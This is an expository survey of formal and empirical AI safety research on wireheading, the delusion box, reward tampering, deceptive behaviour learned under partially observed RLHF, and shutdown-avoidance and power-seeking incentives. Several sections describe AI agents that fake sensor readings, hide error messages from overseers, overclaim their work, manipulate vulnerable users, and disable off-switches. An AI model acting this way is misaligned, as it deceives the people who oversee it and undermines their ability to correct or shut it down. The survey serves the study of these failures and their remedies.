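In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of goal would lead an ideal agent to tamper with its observations. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment consistent with its history and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful here because any bad behaviour must come from the goal rather than a lack of skill.

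The *delusion box* sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a program to the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. The initial program returns each observation unchanged.

A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to report 1 every time. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $r$ its average reward without the box. Programming the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$, that is, $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The box wins when

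$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r = 0.6$ the threshold is 0.71, and with $r = 0.9$ it is 0.91. An agent that earns more from honest work needs more confidence before it switches to the box, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work earns the maximum reward. The calculation also favors honest work by assuming that it earns the maximum in any world without a box. If the agent instead expects honest work to earn 0.6 with or without a box, using the box has the higher expected reward once $P$ passes 0.6. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

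A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose the shortest series of observations that meets the condition has length 3, while honest work takes 10 steps. The box can play the short series immediately, so using it is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$, compared with $2^{-10}$ for honest work. The agent will therefore use the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. This threshold falls as honest work takes longer, so on a slow, difficult task the agent may prefer the shortcut even when it is unlikely to succeed.

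A prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A box that always shows it the same output is perfectly predictable, unlike a complicated world. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will make fewer errors discovering such a box than learning exactly how its environment works, so it will find the box first and use it to block its observations of the world.

Only a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to mostly avoid the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date. A box running the agent's own program gives it no information about the outside world, so using the box constantly would stop the agent from learning. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2012) objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that this goal is very specialised, and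 that designers need a method that works for agents built for other purposes.

Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. For example, the argument about knowledge-seeking covers an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The argument against reward-seeking is stronger because it needs little beyond the inequality above.

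A reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it can still watch for threats. Ring and Orseau considered a special case where the environment may replace the agent's program with one that sets the reward to 0 forever. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program unchanged. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that the mere prospect of tampering later would give a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now.

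### Goals about the inferred state

Hibbard's answer is to define utility on what the agent infers about the world. A person can care whether the dogs in another room are happy without seeing or hearing them, and would gain nothing by watching a film of happy dogs. Hibbard's agent first learns a model $m$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations. Its utility is then an average over the possible histories $s$ of the model's hidden states, weighted by their probabilities:

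$$u(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h, m)\,u_m(h, s)$$

In Hibbard's first example, the environment consists of three true-or-false variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$. At each step, $y$ takes the previous value of $x$, and $z$ takes the previous value of $y$. The new $x$ is true if exactly one of the old $y$ and $z$ was true, except that with probability 0.01 a disturbance reverses it. The agent sees $x$ and $z$ but never $y$. It can also replace both readings with any values it chooses, which gives it a delusion box. It scores 1 at each step if its action matches the current value of $y$, and 0 otherwise.

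During a training period the agent only learns. When it doesn't interfere, the two readings usually cycle through seven patterns. Two variables alone could not produce this cycle, so the agent infers a third. If it fakes the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interference, so something behind the readings must have kept changing in the meantime. After training, the agent looks in its model for "the variable that I do not observe", finds $y$, and starts to pursue its goal.

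With its sensors working, this agent scores 1 at every step, because $y$ always equals the value of $x$ that it saw one step before. If it fakes the readings for one step, it has to predict $x$ instead of seeing it. The prediction is right with probability 0.99, so its expected utility at the next step falls to 0.99. The fake readings do not offset this loss, because they do not appear in the utility function. If the agent keeps faking the readings, undetected disturbances accumulate and affect later values of $x$. Its chance of matching $y$ falls to 96% after seven unseen updates of $x$, 83% after 35 and 72% after 70, and eventually approaches 50%.

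The method also works for a variable that the agent can see. In Hibbard's second example, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns its score by predicting that value one step ahead. It is always right on three of every four steps and right half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it permanently fakes its readings, it averages 0.5.

These results are consistent with Ring and Orseau's. Hibbard's utility is also computed from the agent's history, but that history includes the agent's own actions, whereas the goals that favour the box depend only on observations. An agent that takes into account that it has just covered its lens will not treat the picture on the lens as evidence about the world. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI to any continuous utility function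 of the whole history and proved that a best policy exists. Their theory covers Hibbard's utility functions as well as ordinary rewards, so the designer still has to choose a safe utility function.

### Finding the goal in a learned model

Hibbard's agent keeps observing only because its predictions get worse when it stops. Hibbard acknowledges that if the disturbances never happened, the agent could work out the whole future after a few observations and would lose nothing by blinding itself. It would gain nothing from fake readings either, so it would be indifferent between observing and blinding itself, and any small saving from switching off a sensor would be enough to make it do so. An agent that wrongly believed its world had no disturbances would make the same choice and would not find out that it was wrong.

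A more serious difficulty is that the designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. The description "the variable that I do not observe" works in the example because exactly one variable fits it. If none fits, or several do, the agent has no usable goal. Hibbard's more realistic example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The designer might supply a name, photographs and recordings, and some matching procedure would have to find John Smith and his health in the agent's model. Hibbard assumes such a procedure exists but does not describe one.

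A wrong match would give the agent a new proxy goal. If the procedure picked out the part of the model that represents John Smith's medical record, the agent would keep its sensors in perfect order and watch the record closely, but it would gain by editing the record, just as a reward-seeking agent gains by using the box. The mistake would not be visible in the mathematics, because the agent would still be maximising utility over the real state of the world, but that utility would depend on the record instead of on John Smith himself.

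Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue formally in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that defining utility on states of the world removes the incentive to tamper with sensors only if the utility ignores whether the sensors have been altered. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so "my reward sensor reads 1" is a valid goal about the world, and it gives the agent a reason to tamper with the sensor.

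The approach also depends on the model being accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This reply is fair for large errors but less convincing for small ones, which a planner can seek out because they make a bad plan look good.

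### When the model's concepts change

Even a correct match may not last, because an agent that keeps learning may replace the concepts in which its goal was stated. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and then its goal no longer has an obvious meaning.

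De Blanc proposed translating the goal by finding a map between the old model and the new one. The map should make each model match the other as closely as possible in how actions change the state and in the sensor readings. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five cells.

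A computer search, run ten times from random starting points, produced a sensible best map. The new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new middle cell corresponds to each of the two old middle cells with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end. If the goal had been the third cell from the left, however, the same map would give the new third cell a utility of 0.496 and the new fourth cell a utility of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. That would be the wrong cell if the designer had meant "two steps from the left-hand wall", because the map preserves the structure of the model, and that structure does not determine what the designer meant.

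De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. *Natural Latents* (2025) instead gives conditions under which one agent's hidden variables are guaranteed to translate into another's, even when the conditions hold only approximately. This helps if the things people care about meet the conditions, which a designer would still have to show.

De Blanc points out that a goal stated in observations avoids the translation problem, because the agent's inputs stay the same whatever it comes to believe about atoms. However, such a goal gives the agent a reason to tamper with those inputs. A designer can discourage tampering by defining the goal in terms of the world instead, but that goal may lose its meaning as the agent learns.

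### Learning the goal from a reward signal

Everitt and Hutter tried to keep the convenience of rewards while removing the agent's incentive to fake them. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. This change alone does not remove that incentive, because the agent can fake the evidence.

Their worked example is a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose, and can also jam its reward sensor at any value. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true goal, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the opposite goal, under which a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the program loses on purpose and jams the sensor at 1, it becomes certain that the opposite goal is correct, because a reward of 1 after a loss is possible only under that goal. It therefore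 values this outcome at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position, so it chooses to lose and create false evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter block this with a restriction on actions. The agent makes two separate predictions about each state $s$ that an action might lead to. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will show reward $r$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the state deserves $r$, given the agent's present beliefs about the goal. The agent may take the action only if

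$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every such state. If the chess program loses and jams the sensor, $B$ gives a reward of 1 probability 1, while $C$ gives it probability 1/3, so the restriction forbids the action. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it is worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$. The program prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction, an action's value depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's current beliefs about the goal. The agent can still learn from rewards, but it cannot expect an action to shift those beliefs in a chosen direction. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find the agent's beliefs about its own sensors. The restriction still allows some tampering, such as jamming the sensor at 0 in the neutral position, but the agent gains nothing by it.

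Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor falsely showed the maximum, while the restricted agent, under most settings, could choose only states with an accurate sensor. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they left longer tasks open. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor works properly. In the simulation, two well-chosen states with accurate sensors were enough to ensure this agreement, but ensuring it would be harder with a large learned model. And if the agent's candidate goals include "the sensor reads 1", the original problem can return.

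When the reward comes from people, an agent might also change the people to make them easier to please. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values humans hold at a different time, so that the agent gains nothing by doing this.

### Reward tampering as a causal problem

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse these proposals with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the agent's actions, its rewards and other relevant variables, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable, to a reward. Finding such a path doesn't prove that the agent has the incentive.

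The diagrams separate two problems. An agent may tamper with the reward function, meaning the program that computes its reward, or with the information that program receives. The delusion box is an example of the second problem.

Their example of tampering with the reward function is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change its settings directly. A standard agent changes them so that both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collects everything. One remedy is to have the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to one that gives more reward. But if the agent also foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans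 as though its current function would control all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

In the example of input tampering, the agent sees only four cells of the grid at a time. It can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. The best plan is to cover all four cells with fakes and walk to the goal area. (Researchers have since run real experiments in which an agent can block its camera.)

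A reward based on the whole history of actions and observations can prevent this. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the designer can reward the agent only while its history matches that policy. In the grid, the agent would be rewarded for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it has little practical use, because a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful function would have to reward success by routes the designer had not foreseen.

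Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider rewards computed from the agent's belief state, a version of Hibbard's proposal. If the agent remembers sticking a picture on its lens, its belief about where the diamonds are does not change, and neither does its reward. But updating the agent's model can change which behaviour is rewarded even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose one model writes 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement lists the states in the opposite order and writes (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that depends only on the numbers will then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent improvements to its model. Planning as though the current model will stay in use removes that incentive, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

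Even then, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can earn reward by getting into those belief states, so the original problem recurs with beliefs. A belief state also contains only what the history can reveal. The method works in the grid because the agent starts with a clear lens and can clean it again. If no possible observation showed whether the task was complete, the agent's beliefs would not show it either. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward, which matters because an agent can exploit a badly chosen one without tampering.

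Hibbard's proposal and belief-based rewards both rely on the agent's model of the world, which will always be imperfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, when an agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, an imperfect model will almost unavoidably rank a worse policy above a better one.

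## Proofs about agents trained by people who see only part of what happens

Information can also be hidden from the overseer while the agent sees everything. A language model that installs software can read every file and error message on the computer, but the person who rates its work may see only a short log. If those ratings train the model, it learns to produce logs that look good to the rater, though the software may not be installed correctly.

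Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models on people's judgements. People pick the output they prefer from each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. Earlier mathematical analyses assumed that the people could see everything that mattered, in which case enough comparisons determine which policy is best.

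### Training on how behaviour looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped this assumption. In their model, the agent sees the full state and produces a sequence of states $\vec{s}$ with a total reward, or return, of $G(\vec{s})$. The human sees only the observations $O(\vec{s})$ and has a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each state sequence that might lie behind them. To the human, the sequence therefore appears to be worth

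$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}')$$

If a log could come from a success worth 10 or a failure worth −5, and the human thinks both are equally likely, the human values it at 2.5 whichever happened.

The human chooses between two sequences with some randomness, and the larger the apparent difference, the more often they pick the better-looking one. The frequency of each choice therefore reveals the size of the difference, and unlimited comparisons determine $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to an added constant. A training process that does not account for the human's limited view will treat $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the true return and select the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, although the human wants the highest average $G$, written $J$.

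If the human knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about it, overestimates and underestimates would cancel out, so the two averages would be equal. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic. In their main results, the human's belief stays fixed while training changes the agent.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each state sequence, the *overestimation error* $E^+$ is the amount by which the human overrates it, and the *underestimation error* $E^-$ is the amount by which the human underrates it:

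$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A bar over either symbol means the average for a policy. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and the human overrates it more.
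- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$. The human underrates it less, but it does worse in reality.

Overjustification can be a problem even though it gives the human a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

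Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy $\pi^*$ is truly best but does not look best, and a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks best but is not truly best, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, so for any policy $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ equals $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. Subtracting this equation for $\pi^*$ from the one for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ and rearranging gives

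$$[\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)] + [\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})] = [J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)] + [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse. At least one bracket on the left must then be positive. $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation if the first bracket is positive and overjustification if the second is.

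Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound, under which a worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as it falls short in true return. Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive, just as Africa and Ting's models could inflate their own grades without planning to cheat.

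### The hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further $r$. The human sees only the log. If the drivers appear in the log and CUDA does not, either the agent stopped after the drivers or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. The human's suspicion, $p_H$, is the probability they give to the hidden failure.

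A log that is silent about CUDA therefore looks worth $1 - p_H(5+r)$, while a failure that shows in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when

$$1 - p_H(5 + r) > -4, \quad\text{or}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 5$ the threshold is one half. The table shows the values when CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| Plan | True value | Apparent value, 20% suspicion | Apparent value, 80% suspicion |
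|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 1 | 5 | 2 |

When the human's suspicion is 20%, training selects the plan that hides errors. The human overrates that plan by 4 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. When suspicion is 80%, training selects the honest plan, which is also the best one.

Disliking hidden errors does little to help a human who doesn't suspect them. If the human assigns a probability of only 1% to a hidden failure, the penalty $r$ must exceed 495 to remove the agent's incentive to hide failures. The chance that CUDA installs successfully doesn't affect this threshold, because the two plans differ only when the installation fails.

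Suspicion doesn't always fix the problem. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the best plan is to stop after the drivers. But stopping always produces the suspicious silent log, while trying and hiding errors produces either the same log or a visible success. Hiding therefore looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion, provided success is possible. Above the threshold, the result is overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the failure, only to show that it isn't hiding anything.

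### The sceptical human and the long log

The second example reverses what silence means. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy's default installation logs only errors, so a silent log means either the installation succeeded or the agent never tried it. The agent can also request a detailed log, which proves success but which the human would rather not read. Success adds 5 to the reward, failure subtracts 1, and a detailed log of a success subtracts 1.

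Suppose again that the installation works half the time. Compared with stopping after Python, the true value of the default installation is 2 and that of the installation with a detailed log is 1.5. A sceptical human who thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning success values the default installation at −0.25, stopping at 0.5 and the installation with a detailed log at 1.5. Training therefore selects the detailed log, and the human has to read output they did not want because they distrust silent logs.

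A trusting human does no better. If they give a silent log a 90% chance of meaning success, stopping after Python looks worth 4.5 to them, and the agent learns to stop there and get credit for an installation it didn't attempt. The agent switches to this behavior when the human's estimate passes 30%. It doesn't learn to run the default installation at any level of trust, because it can get the same silent log by not trying, without risking a visible failure.

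Both examples use a human who weighs the evidence in a particular way, but Lang and colleagues give a small example in which no way of weighing it would help. One action usually leads to the best outcome but occasionally to a visibly bad one. A second always leads to a mediocre outcome that looks identical to the best, and a third leads straight to the visibly bad one. Training never selects the first action, whatever the human prefers among the things they can see. If they prefer the good-looking outcome, the second action produces it more reliably, and if they prefer the visibly bad one, the third does.

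### When the designer knows what the human believes

The failures described so far arise partly because training treats apparent returns as true ones. A designer who knew the human's belief could correct for this by looking for a return function that would lead a person with that belief to make the choices the human made.

Several return functions may fit the human's choices. As a matrix, $B$ turns the returns of state sequences into the expected return for each sequence of observations. Lang and colleagues prove that if $G$ is the true return function, the choices are also consistent with $G + G' + c$ for any constant $c$ and any $G'$ that is a sum of rewards for individual states and satisfies $BG' = 0$. They call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. If this set contains only zero, the feedback determines the return function as well as it would with full observation.

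The ambiguity is dangerous in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent told the computer to discard errors. If the human thinks the two cases are equally likely, their choices show only that the two rewards average 10. Both rewards could be 10, or success could earn 0 with normal logging and 20 with errors discarded. An agent trained on the second pair would discard errors, even though the designer had modelled the human perfectly. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, because the states in question also occur in sequences that the human can identify.

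Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a synthetic human, a program that supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of state sequences. They set $r$ to 1, which makes the CUDA threshold 83%.

| Task and chance of success | Human's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that allows for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors |
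| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | tries and logs errors | stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | stops after Python | default installation (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | detailed log | default installation (best) |

Accounting for the human's partial view gave the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF gave it in none. Ambiguity explains the one failure. The theory predicts the same ambiguity in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The test therefore solidly supports the correction only in the NumPy cases, and even there the program had the human's exact belief, which no designer will have. An approximate belief may be enough when there is no ambiguity, since Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in $B$ then cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

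### What the model leaves out

Lang and colleagues assume that people assign probabilities to complete histories of a computer and average over them. They accept that real people don't do this, but argue that the assumption is optimistic and that problems in practice will be at least as bad. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 follow-up, instead models the human as judging features, such as whether a program works, and weighting each by how strongly they believe it is present. This is closer to how a person might read a log, but the designer still has to find out what the person believes.

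The observations in the model depend only on the state of the environment, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent writes the observation itself. Lang and colleagues mention one such case, an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the value is rising when it is not. This limitation applies to much of what language models do, since their users often see little besides the final message.

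The agent in the model also has no hidden information of its own. In practice, it may be unsure whether an installation succeeded, and its report may be wrong because it is mistaken. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learning from comparisons when the learner has to compute belief states from an imperfect model of the environment. Errors in those belief states then carry over into the data from which it estimates the reward. A theory of the common case, in which agent and overseer each lack different information, would have to combine the two problems. (It might also let the human act as well as judge, as some game models do.)

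### Tests with people and language models

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of the prediction. In its experiments, a chatbot advises shoppers and can see a table of each product's features that they can't. Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on ratings given immediately after the conversation, using a larger language model to play the shopper and the rater. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models on sale had 8K resolution, when none did.

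They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, so they would have done better to buy nothing, and 64% regretted their purchase, yet they had rated the conversation 3.74 out of 5. The chatbot writes what the shopper sees, so the experiment extends the prediction to a case that Lang and colleagues' proof does not cover. However, the feedback in training came from a simulated person, and the real participants chose among set questions with answers generated in advance. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the same trained models and found that RLHF had made their output more indifferent to the truth.

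Evidence from human evaluators with too little time is more disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, the models were correct only slightly more often, but people's approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the story answers and 14 for the programs. The share of wrong story answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

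*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the story experiment. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. The language model was given such a short extract that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. When the critics used a newer model and gave both models the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the effect disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people.

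The critique removes most of the story experiment's value as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The experiment is still of some interest as a test of what happens when the source of reward can't see the facts, but it is a messy test because the agent couldn't see them either. Also, when the critics kept the newer model but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose.

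The programming experiment is more reliable, although the critics found that about a third of its problems were also cut short. It rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Evaluators misjudged 31% of programs before training and 46% after. This fits the theory well, because the reward covered only a few easy tests and the programs became harder to judge by such tests.

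Lang and colleagues assume a single human with a fixed belief, but a deployed system deals with many people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an overseer who checks a random sample of conversations would see very little of the manipulation.

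In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how accurately twelve current models report their own work. They asked each agent to review a set of files and compared its final message with the record of what it had opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. Nobody had told the agents to conceal anything. One would expect this behaviour from training on final messages, but the study doesn't show whether such training caused it, because it measured only the behaviour.

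Language models used as judges can have the same limited view. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) looked at judges that grade programs by reading them instead of running them. Two trained models produced many programs with invalid syntax and still kept high scores from these judges. One of the two had received its reward from running the code, so errors that a judge missed during training can't fully explain the bad programs. The judges' scores would have hidden the decline in both models.

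### Showing the overseer more

One remedy is to show overseers more of what happens. Liang and colleagues let the rater see a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the chatbot. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. People advised by a chatbot trained this way averaged 0.43 instead of −0.16, and 23% regretted their purchase. Their immediate ratings were almost the same as before, at 3.69, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

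Li and colleagues add a monitor, a second language model that reads the agent's full record and is rewarded for pointing out deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation, and the agent is penalized if the verifier confirms it. They prove that the agent will behave honestly if the penalty always exceeds the gain from deception and the verifier's errors are too small to make a false accusation score higher than a true one. In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception more than the best alternative, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The proof assumes that the deception is visible in the record, so the guarantee depends on how complete the record is rather than on how much the human sees.

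*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) proposes scoring an agent's report separately from its work, by checking each claim against the record. It warns that rewarding only the absence of false claims would favour reports that leave things out, and suggests that evaluations also include reports with too many caveats. An agent trained against an imperfect detector of false claims may also learn to evade it.

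## Formal models of shutdown and hidden information

An agent that plans several steps ahead can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of staying on. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step of work, and its operator has a 0.5 probability of switching it off permanently after the first step. The agent can spend the first step disabling the switch instead of working. If it plans $H$ steps ahead, its expected reward is $1 + 0.5(H-1)$ for working immediately and $H-1$ for disabling the switch first.

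| Horizon | Work at once | Disable first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 99 |

Disabling wins beyond three steps. An agent that counts only the next reward compares 1 with 0 and never does it. (Researchers have tested whether shorter horizons in training prevent other kinds of unwanted behaviour.)

A smaller risk of shutdown raises the threshold but does not remove the incentive to disable. If the probability of shutdown is $p$, disabling is the better choice when $H$ exceeds $1 + 1/p$, so a 1% risk is enough for an agent that looks more than 101 steps ahead. If the agent has no fixed horizon but discounts later rewards, and the risk is 50%, disabling is the better choice when the discount factor is above 2/3.

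The calculation assumes that the agent knows about the switch, that disabling it always works, and that the agent gets no reward while it is off. A designer could change the last assumption by rewarding the agent while it is off. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it is off, it loses nothing by being switched off, so it has no reason to use a step to disable the switch. But if being off gives more reward than working, the agent gains by getting itself switched off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists among its requirements that the agent should neither block nor trigger the shutdown mechanism, and that it should still do its job well while it is on.

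### Why many goals favour staying on

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. These are *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot. It can't play chess once someone turns it off, so it will act to prevent that, even though nobody programmed it to value survival.

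Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the environment's states. An action "tends to be optimal" if at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places, and can stay in any of them forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to the off state and the three places in 24 ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes wherever the reward is largest, so it shuts down in 6 of the 24 cases and stays on in the other 18. With a thousand places in the room, shutting down would be best in only one case in 1,001. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and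 surviving keeps thousands of outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as the best future reward it can get from there, averaged over many reward functions and rescaled to a reward per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state and on average gets the midpoint of that range. An agent that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

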